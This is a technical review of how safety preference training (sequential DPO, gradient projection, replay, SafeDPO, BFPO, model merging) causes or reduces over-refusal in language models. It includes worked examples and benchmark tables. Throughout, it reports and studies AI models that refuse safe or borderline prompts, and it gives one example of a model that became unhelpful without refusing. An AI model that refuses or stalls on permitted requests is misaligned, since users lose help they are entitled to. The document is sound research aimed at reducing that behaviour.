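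The tradeoff between refusing safe prompts and answering harmful ones can still improve a great deal. Replacing Alpaca with matched examples lowered refusals of hard borderline prompts by 41 points and raised successful harmful requests by under 7. A tradeoff this favorable is easier to achieve when a model starts out refusing almost everything, as this one did, than when it already refuses only a fifth of safe prompts. Some of the remaining conflict may also come from disagreement about labels. If raters dispute a third of the supposedly safe prompts, a model can't answer all the prompts in that set, whatever its training data, without giving answers that some people consider harmful.

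Several of these projects changed the data but kept the loss fixed. *Refuse without Refusal* and *FalseReject* used supervised fine-tuning, and Xue and colleagues used supervised and reinforcement learning separately. Zhang and colleagues compared targets under both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and Bilibili's engineers compared refusals under DPO. Huang and colleagues also kept DPO fixed while increasing the amount of MORA data, and theirs is the only one of these comparisons to use a harmlessness stage after a helpfulness stage.

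None of the DPO comparisons measured refusals of borderline prompts, so the evidence that data cause over-refusal in sequential DPO comes largely from other kinds of training. A small experiment could test the claim directly. A developer could add a few hundred matched safe pairs, with an answer preferred to a refusal, to the harmlessness stage of plain sequential DPO and count refusals on XSTest and OR-Bench. An equal number of unrelated safe pairs would serve as the control.

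## The view that the stages interfere in the model's weights

A harmlessness stage changes the same weights that store what the model has already learned about helpfulness, so it may damage that learning even if the data and the loss are sound. Neural networks trained on one task and then another often lose much of what they learned from the first. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and the study of how to prevent it is called continual learning.

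Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, apply this idea to safety training. They want to reduce the alignment tax, the general ability a model loses during safety training. They do not claim that interference in the weights explains all of the tax, and they name the training data, badly calibrated refusals and optimizer settings as other possible causes. Their method changes the direction in which each training step moves the weights, without changing the data or the loss function.

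### Projection and replay in two dimensions

The gradient of a loss has one number for each weight and points in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Each training step moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. If g is the gradient and Δ is the change in the weights, the loss changes by approximately g · Δ, the sum of the products of matching entries.

Suppose a model has two weights. The gradient of its helpfulness loss is (3, 4), and the gradient of its harmlessness loss is (1, −2). With a learning rate of 0.1, an ordinary harmlessness step is (−0.1, 0.2). This step lowers the harmlessness loss by 0.5 but raises the helpfulness loss by 3 × (−0.1) + 4 × 0.2 = 0.5.

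Gradient projection removes the part of the harmlessness gradient that lies along the helpfulness gradient. The helpfulness gradient (3, 4) has length 5, so the unit vector in its direction is u = (0.6, 0.8). The dot product of (1, −2) and u is −1, and subtracting −1 × u from (1, −2) leaves (1.6, −1.2), which is at right angles to (3, 4). A step with this projected gradient lowers the harmlessness loss by 0.4, a fifth less than a step with the original gradient, and leaves the helpfulness loss unchanged, at least if the step is small.

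An older remedy is replay, which mixes data from the earlier task into the new stage. In effect, it adds the two gradients together.

| Training step | Gradient used | Harmlessness loss | Helpfulness loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (1, −2) | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Projected | (1.6, −1.2) | −0.4 | 0 |
| Replay, equal weights | (4, 2) | 0 | −2.0 |

With equal weights, replay improves helpfulness so strongly here that harmlessness does not improve. With a weight of 0.2 on the helpfulness gradient, the sum is (1.6, −1.2), which equals the projected gradient. Projection is therefore equivalent to replay with a weight that is recalculated at every step to keep the old loss constant.

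Projection makes a training step less effective when the two gradients agree. If the harmlessness gradient were (2, 1), an ordinary step would lower the harmlessness loss by 0.5 and the helpfulness loss by 1.0. Projection would remove the shared part and leave (0.8, −0.6), which lowers the harmlessness loss by only 0.1 and leaves the helpfulness loss unchanged. SPO instead strengthens training on pairs where the two preferences agree. If the two gradients are already at right angles, projection changes nothing.

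### OGPSA

Sun and colleagues call their method orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment (OGPSA). It uses 200 examples from UltraFeedback to represent helpfulness and 200 from HaluEval, a collection of correct and made-up answers, to represent truthfulness. It calculates a gradient for each set, then subtracts the part of each safety gradient that is a combination of the two. The gradients for the two sets shift as the model changes, so OGPSA recalculates them every 5 steps in DPO and every 30 in supervised fine-tuning.

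The researchers trained two chat models on 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts. GPT-4o-mini wrote a refusal for each prompt, and this refusal was the target in supervised fine-tuning and the preferred response in DPO. The rejected response was the most unsafe answer in the dataset. Other researchers blame over-refusal on data like this, in which every preferred response is a refusal.

The table shows the results of supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The replay runs added 10,000 UltraFeedback examples. The XSTest and WildChat columns show the share of unsafe or toxic prompts that the model refused, and StrongREJECT measures resistance to attacks. SimpleQA contains short factual questions, and IFEval contains instructions that a script can check.

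| Model and training | XSTest, unsafe | WildChat | StrongREJECT | SimpleQA | IFEval | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 65.5 | 16.0 | 44.8 | 3.33 | 64.3 | – |
| Ordinary training | 92.5 | 65.8 | 95.5 | 0.53 | 51.9 | 33.98 |
| With replay | 87.5 | 35.2 | 73.2 | 3.49 | 56.9 | 18.99 |
| With OGPSA | 90.5 | 63.6 | 97.1 | 3.03 | 64.0 | 42.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 88.5 | 15.8 | 56.6 | 1.90 | 67.3 | – |
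| Ordinary training | 87.0 | 59.4 | 99.9 | 0.28 | 43.3 | 19.74 |
| With replay | 89.0 | 17.6 | 75.7 | 4.05 | 59.2 | 16.82 |
| With OGPSA | 91.5 | 45.8 | 94.5 | 3.28 | 57.7 | 32.98 |

The XSTest figures do not measure over-refusal, because Sun and colleagues used only the unsafe prompts.

The average gains are also less impressive than they look. Each is the mean percentage change from the original model over ten benchmarks, so a benchmark with a very low starting score can dominate it. On Qwen, SimpleQA accounts for about 86% of OGPSA's advantage over ordinary training, although the two SimpleQA scores differ by only 2.5 percentage points. On Llama, the average gain over the nine benchmarks other than SimpleQA is lower with OGPSA (28.6%) than without it (31.4%), mainly because the model trained with OGPSA refused fewer toxic WildChat prompts. IFEval scores recovered by 12 points on Qwen and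 14 on Llama, which is better evidence that projection protects a useful ability.

It may protect the habit of answering questions. Ordinary training reduced Qwen's SimpleQA score by more than four fifths, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell only from 73.5% to 72.1%. A model that had forgotten facts should do worse on both. Qwen may instead have declined to answer many short factual questions after safety training, which would be a form of over-refusal. An experiment with supervised fine-tuning fits this reading. With 200 school maths problems as the only reference data, OGPSA kept the SimpleQA score at 3.44%, compared with 0.79% for ordinary fine-tuning, even though maths problems contain few of the facts that SimpleQA tests. But with UltraFeedback alone the score was only 1.16%, so not every kind of useful answer gives the same protection.

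The direction of the projection matters. In the DPO experiments on Qwen, OGPSA raised the SimpleQA score from 1.57% to 3.35%. When the researchers calculated the reference gradients only once, the score was 1.50%, so projecting out outdated directions did not improve this ability.

OGPSA also made Qwen safer than ordinary DPO did, with a StrongREJECT score of 72.6% compared with 63.6%. The theory does not predict this, because a projected step of the same size can't lower the safety loss faster than an ordinary one. The optimizer may have rescaled the projected gradients, or the model may have generalized better.

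### Protecting a layer's outputs

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, protect the outputs of individual layers. A layer multiplies its input k by a weight matrix W. If a safety update Δ satisfies Δk = 0, then

(W + Δ)k = Wk,

and the layer's output for that input stays the same. If an ordinary prompt reaches a layer as (3, 4), for example, a row of weights can change by (−0.16, 0.12) without any effect on the output. This holds for an update of any size, whereas OGPSA's protection is reliable only for small steps.

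The inputs to a layer vary at least slightly in almost every direction, so a useful update can't leave the layer's outputs exactly unchanged for all of them. The method, null-space constrained policy optimization (NSPO), collects the inputs that 1,000 common-sense, maths and coding examples produce at each layer. It finds the directions in which these inputs barely vary and allows safety training to change the weights only in those directions. Niu and colleagues train with reinforcement learning and use a Llama Guard model to provide the safety rewards.

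On HarmBench, NSPO cut attack success from 13.8% to 0.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 7.5% to 0.2% for Llama 3 8B. Accuracy on school maths hardly changed for Qwen and rose by one point for Llama. The win rate on ordinary AlpacaEval requests stayed at 94% for Qwen and fell from 96% to 93% for Llama, so neither model can have refused more than about 7% of these requests. But none of the 14 main benchmarks consists of borderline prompts, so the results don't show whether NSPO prevents over-refusal.

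Niu and colleagues also compared projection with the usual KL penalty. Without either, reinforcement learning made the models safe but reduced their general ability. Adding the KL penalty preserved that ability but lost much of the safety. NSPO, which uses projection instead of the penalty, preserved most of both. This result supports a criticism that proponents of SPO also make, that β restrains useful and harmful changes alike.

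Another of their comparisons is some evidence against the idea that safety and ability conflict in the weights. On Llama 3 8B, DPO with safety labels lowered school maths accuracy from 75.4% to 62.6%. DPO with helpfulness labels from the same dataset lowered it further, to 60.0%. Training on a narrow collection of mostly dangerous prompts may therefore damage unrelated abilities whichever response the labels prefer. On Qwen, both kinds of training lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, so the damage also depends on the model.

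### How harmful prompts affect borderline ones

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) address over-refusal directly in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*. They first calculated a separate gradient for each of 200 harmful prompts paired with a refusal. Ten directions accounted for 78% of the gradients' total squared length, so updates from different harmful prompts tend to reinforce one another.

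Similar wording in the refusals explains much of this overlap, but the harmful prompts add to it. When the researchers paired the same refusals with harmless prompts, the ten strongest directions accounted for 57%, compared with 29% for the original helpful answers to those prompts.

Chen and colleagues then asked how these updates affect the model's response to a borderline prompt. Suppose again that a model has two weights and that its fine-tuning loss has the following gradients.

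| Training example | Gradient |
|---|---|
| Harmful prompt with a refusal | (2, 0) |
| Borderline prompt with a refusal | (1.5, 1) |
| Borderline prompt with an answer | (0.5, 1.2) |

At a learning rate of 0.1, a training step on the harmful prompt raises the log probability of refusing the borderline prompt by 0.1 × 2 × 1.5 = 0.30, but raises that of the answer by only 0.10. Refusal becomes more likely relative to the answer, even though no two of these gradients point in opposing directions.

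The researchers checked this on 200 new borderline prompts for each of three chat models. For 70% to 84% of the prompts, the effect along the shared directions was towards refusal and strong enough to outweigh any effect outside them. But the predicted changes correlated only weakly (0.24 to 0.37) with the actual changes after a training step. The mechanism seems real, but it leaves much of the change on any given prompt unexplained.

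Their method, GOAL, leaves the harmful prompts' gradients intact so that safety training keeps its full strength. Instead, it projects the gradients of borderline prompts with helpful answers, removing their components in the ten shared directions. The example shows how this can help even though the harmful prompts cause the problem. An ordinary step on the borderline prompt's answer raises the answer's log probability by 0.169 and the refusal's by 0.195, so training on the correct answer slightly favours the refusal. With the first entry of the gradient removed, the increases are 0.144 for the answer and 0.120 for the refusal, so the step favours the answer.

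GOAL has a second loss term that pushes apart the model's internal representations of harmful and borderline prompts. The table shows the share of hard OR-Bench prompts that each model answered. All the trained versions used the same 500 examples, 100 of which were borderline prompts with helpful answers.

| Model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Projection only | Full GOAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
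| Gemma 7B | 62.3% | 58.1% | 66.0% | 70.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 26.5% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 77.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.0% | 59.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% |

Projection alone added 6 to 11 points to ordinary fine-tuning, and safety scores changed by no more than about a point. This is the most direct evidence that interference in the weights contributes to over-refusal. For the two Llama models, however, most of the improvement came from labelled examples. Chen and colleagues also measured how strongly each model preferred a refusal to the correct answer on new borderline prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning produced 83% to 92% of the reduction in this preference, and projection produced the rest. That favours the view that the data matter most, although the Gemma results show that labelled examples are not always enough.

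PCGrad, an earlier method, projects gradients only when they point in opposing directions. Llama 2 7B trained with PCGrad answered 67.0% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, barely more than with ordinary fine-tuning. This suggests that training can harm the model's responses to borderline prompts even when the gradients of different training goals don't oppose each other. Halving the weight on harmful prompts raised the figure to 68.6%, but safety on a set of harmful requests fell from 96% to 86%. With projection, the model answered more prompts and safety stayed at 95%, so changing the direction of training helped more than reducing its strength.

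These experiments used supervised fine-tuning on models that were already safety-trained. Nobody has yet shown that GOAL works in the harmlessness stage of sequential DPO, where the data may contain no borderline prompts whose gradients it could project.

### Replaying earlier data

Replay is simpler than projection, since a developer only has to mix old examples into the new data. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, it preserved SimpleQA scores slightly better than OGPSA and did about as well on Llama's IFEval score. But it did much worse on safety. Llama's StrongREJECT score was 75.7% with replay and 94.5% with OGPSA. When the researchers used DPO without the earlier fine-tuning stage, replay left Llama at 57.3%, almost exactly where it started, while ordinary DPO reached 97.7%.

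Replay may have used too many general examples, at one for every safety example, much as equal weights stopped progress on harmlessness in the two-weight calculation. Sun and colleagues report only this ratio, so a smaller share of general examples might have balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better. Replay also took longer in supervised fine-tuning, at 4 hours 5 minutes, compared with 2 hours 56 minutes for OGPSA and 1 hour 49 minutes for ordinary training.

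The choice of examples matters too. Replaying UltraFeedback helps a model keep answering ordinary requests, but few of those requests resemble dangerous ones. The work on refusal triggers suggests that a few hundred safe prompts closely matched to dangerous ones might prevent refusals of borderline requests better than thousands of general examples. In sequential DPO, a developer could replay helpfulness pairs from the first stage, but these would help with borderline prompts only if they included some.

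*LifeAlign* (2025), which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, combines preference optimization with a memory for models that undergo alignment repeatedly. Under its scoring guide, a judge rates each response from 1 to 10, and an empty reply or a refusal of an ordinary safe prompt gets a 1, lower than even a completely wrong answer. Counting the 1s would roughly show how many refusals there were, which an average over all responses would hide.

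### Sequential DPO on four datasets

Bhandari and colleagues looked for interference in plain sequential DPO. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two preferences from each of four datasets, in both orders, using LoRA and one epoch per stage. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF supplied helpfulness and harmlessness pairs. The researchers built verbosity and coherence pairs from HelpSteer2, and instruction-following and honesty pairs from UltraFeedback.

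After each stage, they measured the average margin on new pairs relative to the original model. They also measured accuracy, the share of pairs on which the gap between the preferred and the rejected response was wider than before training, so 50% means no overall improvement. The table shows what happened to the first preference during the second stage. The last column gives the cosine of the angle between the gradients for the two preferences, which is −1 for opposite directions, 0 for a right angle and 1 for the same direction.

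| First preference → second | Margin on the first | Accuracy on the first | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: helpful → harmless | 0.731 → 0.228 | 66.1% → 55.4% | −0.007 |
| HH-RLHF: harmless → helpful | 0.925 → 0.707 | 67.0% → 61.4% | −0.004 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpful → harmless | 0.622 → 1.230 | 67.3% → 57.4% | +0.028 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmless → helpful | 14.071 → 16.930 | 95.6% → 95.9% | −0.003 |
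| HelpSteer2: verbosity → coherence | 4.048 → 3.776 | 86.1% → 80.1% | 0.000 |
| HelpSteer2: coherence → verbosity | 0.925 → 0.720 | 66.0% → 57.0% | −0.002 |
| UltraFeedback: instructions → honesty | 8.195 → 15.114 | 85.1% → 87.8% | +0.004 |
| UltraFeedback: honesty → instructions | 5.331 → 13.114 | 82.4% → 84.1% | −0.001 |

On HH-RLHF, the helpfulness margin fell by 68.8% during harmlessness training. In the reverse order, the harmlessness margin fell by only 23.6%, and neither preference disappeared in either case. The HelpSteer2 preferences lost 6.7% and 22.2% of their margins, and the two UltraFeedback preferences strengthened each other.

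The PKU-SafeRLHF results are harder to interpret. Harmlessness survived later helpfulness training, probably because its signal was so strong. Many of these pairs contrast a refusal-like response with a clearly unsafe one, and the first stage produced a margin of 14, compared with 0.9 on HH-RLHF. When harmlessness training came second, the average helpfulness margin doubled, but accuracy fell by almost 10 points. Large gains on some pairs can raise an average even if the model gets worse on many others. Bhandari and colleagues consider the fall in accuracy the clearer evidence, so helpfulness did suffer on this dataset.

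Losses were also uneven across individual pairs. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on HH-RLHF, the model improved on only 39.3% of the helpfulness pairs, as measured by average log probability per token. The quarter of pairs with the highest margins after stage one lost the most, while the quarter with the lowest hardly changed. On UltraFeedback, the quarter with the highest margins gained the most.

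### Forgetting or a side effect

The same experiments can help separate forgetting from a more general side effect of the second dataset. Each dataset came second in one order and first in the other, when the model had not yet learned the other preference from these data. The table compares the change in the other preference's margin when each dataset came first and when it came second.

| Training data | Other preference | Change as stage one | Change as stage two |
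|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF harmlessness | Helpfulness | −0.508 | −0.503 |
| HH-RLHF helpfulness | Harmlessness | −0.362 | −0.218 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF harmlessness | Helpfulness | +0.761 | +0.608 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF helpfulness | Harmlessness | +1.318 | +2.859 |
| HelpSteer2 coherence | Verbosity | −0.363 | −0.273 |
| HelpSteer2 verbosity | Coherence | −0.005 | −0.205 |
| UltraFeedback honesty | Instruction-following | +6.152 | +6.919 |
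| UltraFeedback instructions | Honesty | +7.471 | +7.783 |

The change has the same direction in every row and a similar size in most. Harmlessness training on HH-RLHF lowers the helpfulness margin by about 0.5 whether or not a helpfulness stage came before it. The gain from the helpfulness stage remains, so harmlessness training does not seem to overwrite what the model learned there.

That is also close to what the ideal theory of sequential DPO predicts, since in that theory the effects of the two stages add up and their order makes no difference. The final HH-RLHF models trained in the two orders had helpfulness margins of 0.228 and 0.283 and harmlessness margins of 0.609 and 0.707, so the order mattered fairly little. Wachi and colleagues mostly found the same for SACPO. Each figure comes from a single run, and the original model was already a chat model, so it had helpful habits it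 could lose. Still, these results fit a side effect of the data better than they fit catastrophic forgetting of the earlier stage.

### What the right angles mean

The gradients for the two preferences were nearly at right angles in all eight runs, with average angles between 88.4° and 90.4°. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that direct opposition between gradients is probably not the main cause of the changes. Instead, they suggest gradual drift, unequal signal strength or a lack of exposure to earlier data. They describe the evidence as suggestive because they measured only the LoRA weights and used one fixed batch for the earlier preference.

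Sun and colleagues leave measurements of gradient conflict to future work, so the angles between gradients in their experiments are unknown. If the cosines were also near −0.007, OGPSA should have had almost nothing to remove, because projection would take away a component only 0.7% as long as the gradient. Yet OGPSA changed the results considerably. However, the two groups compared different things. OGPSA projects out gradients calculated from general data, in ordinary training of the full model, where every preferred response is a refusal.

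Gradients can also have a measured cosine near zero when there is real opposition between them. A gradient from a small batch contains a lot of random variation, and unrelated random directions are almost exactly at right angles when a model has millions of weights. If the consistent part made up only a tenth of each gradient's length, a true cosine of −0.5 would be measured as about −0.005. Over many steps, the random parts would mostly cancel while the consistent parts accumulated. In Bhandari and colleagues' LoRA, which has 84 million trainable weights, the cosine between two random directions would typically have a magnitude of about 0.0001, so even −0.007 is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

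The measured opposition between the gradients is too small to explain the results by itself. During the HH-RLHF harmlessness stage, the harmlessness margin rose by 0.971 and the helpfulness margin fell by 0.503. If the two gradients were equally long and their cosine really was −0.007, the same steps would have lowered the helpfulness margin by only about 0.007. Either the measurement greatly understates the opposition, or most of the drop in helpfulness has a cause that this comparison of gradients does not capture.

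Bhandari and colleagues also found that the second stage moved the LoRA weights at right angles to their position after stage one, and they cite this as supporting evidence that the second stage does not reverse the first. But one of LoRA's two matrices starts with random values. With the usual settings, those values alone would give the weights a length of about 48.9 for this model, and the measured lengths after stage one were between 48.8 and 49.4. The position after stage one was therefore almost entirely the random starting point, so a right angle to it is very little evidence that stage two preserved what stage one learned. Comparing the movement in stage two with the movement in stage one would have been a better test.

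GOAL's findings are consistent with the right angles that Bhandari and colleagues found, because the two studies compared different gradients. Chen and colleagues compared the gradient from harmful prompts with the gradients for refusing and for answering the same borderline prompt. They argue that refusals spread when the gradient from harmful prompts raises the probability of a refusal more than that of an answer, which can happen even when the gradients do not oppose each other. Bhandari and colleagues compared the gradients for two sets of preference pairs, and a typical helpfulness pair ranks one ordinary answer above another. They also scored fixed responses and never counted refusals, so they could have missed a spread of refusals.

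### A measurement that would decide

To find out whether interference causes the refusals, researchers would have to measure both in the same run of sequential DPO. At regular intervals in the harmlessness stage, they could take a few hundred borderline and ordinary safe prompts and calculate the gradient of

log π(refusal|x) − log π(answer|x).

The dot product of this gradient with the actual change in the weights predicts how far each training step moves the model toward refusing prompt x. Using the actual change accounts for the optimizer's rescaling of gradients, and adding up the predictions over many steps would reduce the noise. The researchers would also run the model on the prompts at every checkpoint and count its refusals. If the predicted shifts were large on the prompts that the model began to refuse and small on the others, interference would be a good explanation.

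An intervention would make the case stronger. One training run could remove from each harmlessness update the component that favours refusing safe prompts, and a control run could remove an equally large component in a random direction. If both models still refused dangerous requests but only the first avoided over-refusal, that specific direction would be the cause. Repeating the harmlessness stage on a model that had no helpfulness training would show whether over-refusal depends on forgetting that training.

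## Training in stages compared with joint training and merging

Models still refuse safe questions when developers teach helpfulness and harmlessness at once, or train a helpful model and a harmless one separately and merge them. In some experiments, these models refuse safe questions more often than models trained in stages, so training in stages alone does not explain over-refusal. Joint training does seem to preserve more helpfulness than training in stages when everything else is the same, but few experiments make that comparison.

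### Mixing two rankings

The simplest joint method puts the helpfulness and harmlessness pairs into one dataset and runs DPO once. In datasets such as PKU-SafeRLHF, which rank the same pairs on both criteria, a pair with conflicting rankings then appears twice with opposite labels. Each response wins half the time, so DPO's best margin is log(0.5/0.5), which is zero. On the serial-killer prompt, training would favour neither the full answer nor the refusal. In staged training, each stage uses only one of the two labels, so it can keep increasing the margin in favour of the response that label prefers.

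A developer who wants the model to prefer the refusal on that prompt needs a rule for combining the labels. In their mixed-data baseline, Lou and colleagues gave harmlessness priority and ranked pairs of two harmless responses at random. This rule ranks the refusal above the serial-killer instructions. But when a safe question has a good answer and a refusal, both are harmless, so their ranking is random. This discards the helpfulness label where it would do most to discourage over-refusal.

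A better rule keeps the helpfulness label when both responses are safe and uses the harmlessness label otherwise. Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) used this rule as a simple baseline in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, and two more complex methods build on the same idea.

### SafeDPO

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, start from a strict requirement that the model should never give an unsafe response. They take pairs ranked by helpfulness, with a safe or unsafe label on each response, and treat them in one of three ways:

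- If the preferred response is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, the two swap places.
- If both are unsafe, the pair is dropped.

DPO then runs once on the result, with the loss

−log σ( m − Δ·d ),

where m is the usual margin, d is 1 if the rejected response is unsafe and 0 if both are safe, and Δ is a setting, 10 in the main experiments. Δ plays the same part as the penalty C in the BSO method of Nguyen and colleagues, so it resembles the safety strength λ.

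Kim and colleagues prove that Δ does not change the ideal model. After the swap, a safe response is always preferred to an unsafe one, so the best margin is infinite with or without Δ. In a real run, though, Δ has a large effect. Plain DPO reaches a loss of 0.127 on a pair at a margin of 2. With Δ = 10, a pair of one safe and one unsafe response needs a margin of 12 for the same loss, which at β = 0.1 is a shift of 120 in log probability. Such a pair also starts with nearly twice the weight of a pair of two safe responses.

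The researchers trained a 7B Alpaca model on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. A cost model rated about 97% of its responses to the test questions as harmless, compared with 77% for DPO on the harmlessness labels alone. It was also more helpful than the model trained only on those labels, probably because it still learned from the helpfulness ranking of safe pairs. When the researchers dropped the pairs with an unsafe preferred response, without swapping any, about 50% of responses were harmless.

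Kim and colleagues then measured over-refusal on XSTest, counting partial refusals as well as full ones.

| Method | Safe prompts refused | Harmless replies to unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness only | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO, harmlessness only | 4.0% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SACPO | 2.4% | 86.0% |
| P-SACPO | 1.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

SafeDPO, which uses joint training, refused 31 of the 250 safe prompts, while SACPO, which trains in two stages, refused 6. The difference is too large to be due to chance. But SafeDPO also gave no harmful replies, and the SACPO models were released checkpoints that Kim and colleagues had not trained, so the result doesn't show that joint training causes more refusals. A fairer test would adjust λ or Δ until the two methods were equally safe, then compare refusals.

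In a summary for the ICLR 2026 conference, Kim and colleagues write that strict safety comes "at the cost of conservativeness". They explain that a model forbidden to give any unsafe response becomes cautious about prompts that merely look unsafe. The strict requirement alone would not have this effect on an ideal model. In the three-response example, removing the harmful reply entirely leaves the safe answer at 95% probability and the refusal at 5%. Spillover from dangerous prompts must also contribute, and a large Δ would give it more time to build up.

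### BFPO

Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, combine the labels into one ranking of all responses. A safe and helpful response comes first, followed by a safe but unhelpful one, then a harmful but unhelpful one. A detailed harmful answer comes last, since it does the most damage. The method, BFPO, turns this ranking into a number for each pair:

g = 1.5·s₁ − 0.5·s₂ − α.

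Here s₁ is 1 if the more helpful response is safe and 0 if it isn't, and s₂ is the same for the less helpful response. The loss is

( φ − g/τ )²,

where φ is the shift in log probability toward the more helpful response. As in IPO, each pair has a fixed target. With the published settings, α = 0.5 and τ = 0.01, the target is 100, 50, −50 or −100, and a negative number means that the less helpful response should gain.

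The table compares how the methods treat the same pairs.

| Pair | Lou and colleagues' mixing rule | SafeDPO | BFPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful full answer, safe refusal | Refusal wins | Refusal wins, with Δ added | Shift of 100 toward the refusal |
| Safe full answer, safe refusal | Random | Answer wins | Shift of 50 toward the answer |
| Two harmful answers, one more detailed | Less harmful one wins | Dropped | Shift of 50 toward the less detailed one |

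At the start of training, BFPO pushes the model twice as hard on a pair that compares a refusal with a harmful answer as on one that compares a good answer with a needless refusal. BFPO's limits are far looser than IPO's in the earlier example, where the target was a shift of 5.

Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on 30,000 UltraFeedback pairs for helpfulness and 30,000 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs for safety. The helpfulness scores below are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and they are low because this version of AlpacaEval uses a much stronger opponent. The last column shows the share of replies that were harmless on prompts designed to elicit harmful content.

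| Data and loss | Helpfulness | Harmless replies |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data, DPO | 11.0 | 62.9% |
| Safety data, DPO | 4.3 | 96.9% |
| Both, DPO | 14.7 | 39.7% |
| Both, IPO | 13.2 | 89.8% |
| Both, BFPO | 13.3 | 95.2% |

Plain DPO on the mixed data failed in the opposite way from Lou and colleagues' sequential model. It produced the most helpful model in the table but also the least safe, behind even the one that had seen no safety pairs in preference training. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model trained on a naive mixture tends to follow one of the two datasets, and that the right proportion is hard to find. But IPO, trained on the same mixture, produced harmless replies nearly 90% of the time, so most of BFPO's advantage over DPO comes from the squared loss, and the rest from the global ranking.

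The proportion of safety data also matters for BFPO, which normally draws equal numbers of helpfulness and safety pairs for each training step. In a comparison with α set to 0, sampling at random from the combined data raised the helpfulness score from 12.8 to 15.6 and lowered the share of harmless replies from 92.9% to 88.8%.

The experiment did not include borderline prompts, but one example shows how a model can become unhelpful without refusing, which a count of refusals would not detect. When a user asked for a snippet of Python code with a loop, the model trained only on safety data replied that Python has loops and described what they do, but gave no code.

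### Averaging a helpful and a harmless model

In merging, a developer trains one copy of a model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then averages their weights. This requires neither training in stages nor mixing the two kinds of data. P-SACPO also averages the weights of two models, but one of them has already been trained in both stages.

When changes to a model's weights are small, its log probabilities change roughly in proportion, so averaging two models' weights equally should keep about half of each model's effect. In the three-response example with a spillover of 3 to the refusal, sequential training produced refusals 52% of the time and harmful replies 0.5% of the time. Halving both rewards, which in theory approximates averaging, lowers the refusal rate to 38% but raises the rate of harmful replies to 5%.

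Lou and colleagues found no such dilution when they merged two DPO models trained separately on their altered data. SPO beat the merged model on 79.0% of AlpacaEval questions but on only 41.2% of the PKU-SafeRLHF safety prompts. Its win rates against plain sequential DPO at 7B were similar, at 78.0% and 40.5%. Removing the stages therefore left the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness almost unchanged.

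Lou and colleagues suggest that the harmless model dominates the average because harmless responses, particularly refusals, follow simpler patterns than helpful ones. This fits the earlier evidence on fixed refusals. The merged model may still refuse when averaging halves the change to the first few words of a reply, but it may not answer well with only half of the changes that make an answer good. Lou and colleagues did not count the merged model's refusals, so this explanation remains a plausible guess.

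Merging reward models also worked poorly. The helpfulness model correctly ranked 67.1% of helpfulness pairs and 37.1% of harmlessness pairs, and the harmlessness model correctly ranked 35.4% and 71.0%. Their average scored 51.2% and 48.2%, about the same as guessing. Conflict between the labels limits the accuracy of any single score, but it doesn't fully explain this result. When a pair's two labels conflict, a scorer matches exactly one of them, and when they agree, it matches both or neither. If both tests used the same pairs, accuracies that add up to about 100% mean that the merged model's accuracy was about chance even where the labels agreed.

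On HelpSteer2, where the qualities conflict less and stock refusals are not an issue, SPO, which trains in stages, beat a merger of four separate DPO models on all four qualities: helpfulness (66.2%), correctness (67.7%), coherence (73.5%) and verbosity (53.3%). It had smaller leads over plain sequential DPO on the first three and was slightly behind on verbosity.

In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared 12 merging methods with three ways of mixing data for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and found merging better overall. Their own merging method beat mixed-data training by 2% to 5% and other merging methods by 1% to 3%.

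Besides averaging the models' weights, it breaks each model's change in every layer into separate directions and sets different models' directions at right angles to reduce interference. It gives more influence to models with unusually large changes in some weights, on the assumption that small changes are mostly noise from the preference labels, and it keeps more directions in layers where most weights barely moved. Lou and colleagues tested only simple merging, so their results don't rule out a more careful version. But gains of a few per cent would not fix a model that refuses nearly half of ordinary questions.

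### Preference vectors

Liang and colleagues combine the changes that training makes to a model instead of averaging the finished models. They train four copies of a fine-tuned model with DPO: one for helpfulness, one for harmlessness, and one for the opposite of each, which they get by reversing the labels. Subtracting the weights of the unhelpful model from those of the helpful one gives a helpfulness vector, and the harmful and harmless models give a harmlessness vector in the same way. The final weights are

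base + η_H · (helpfulness vector) + η_S · (harmlessness vector).

If a weight is 1.0 in the base model, 1.3 in the helpful model and 0.8 in the unhelpful one, its entry in the helpfulness vector is 1.3 − 0.8 = 0.5. If the same weight is 0.9 in the harmless model and 1.2 in the harmful one, its entry in the harmlessness vector is 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3. With both η settings at 1, the merged weight is 1.0 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 1.2. A developer who finds the model too cautious can lower η_S to 0.5, which changes the merged weight to 1.35. This takes seconds and requires no training. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, helpfulness and harmlessness changed smoothly as the researchers varied the settings between −1 and 1.

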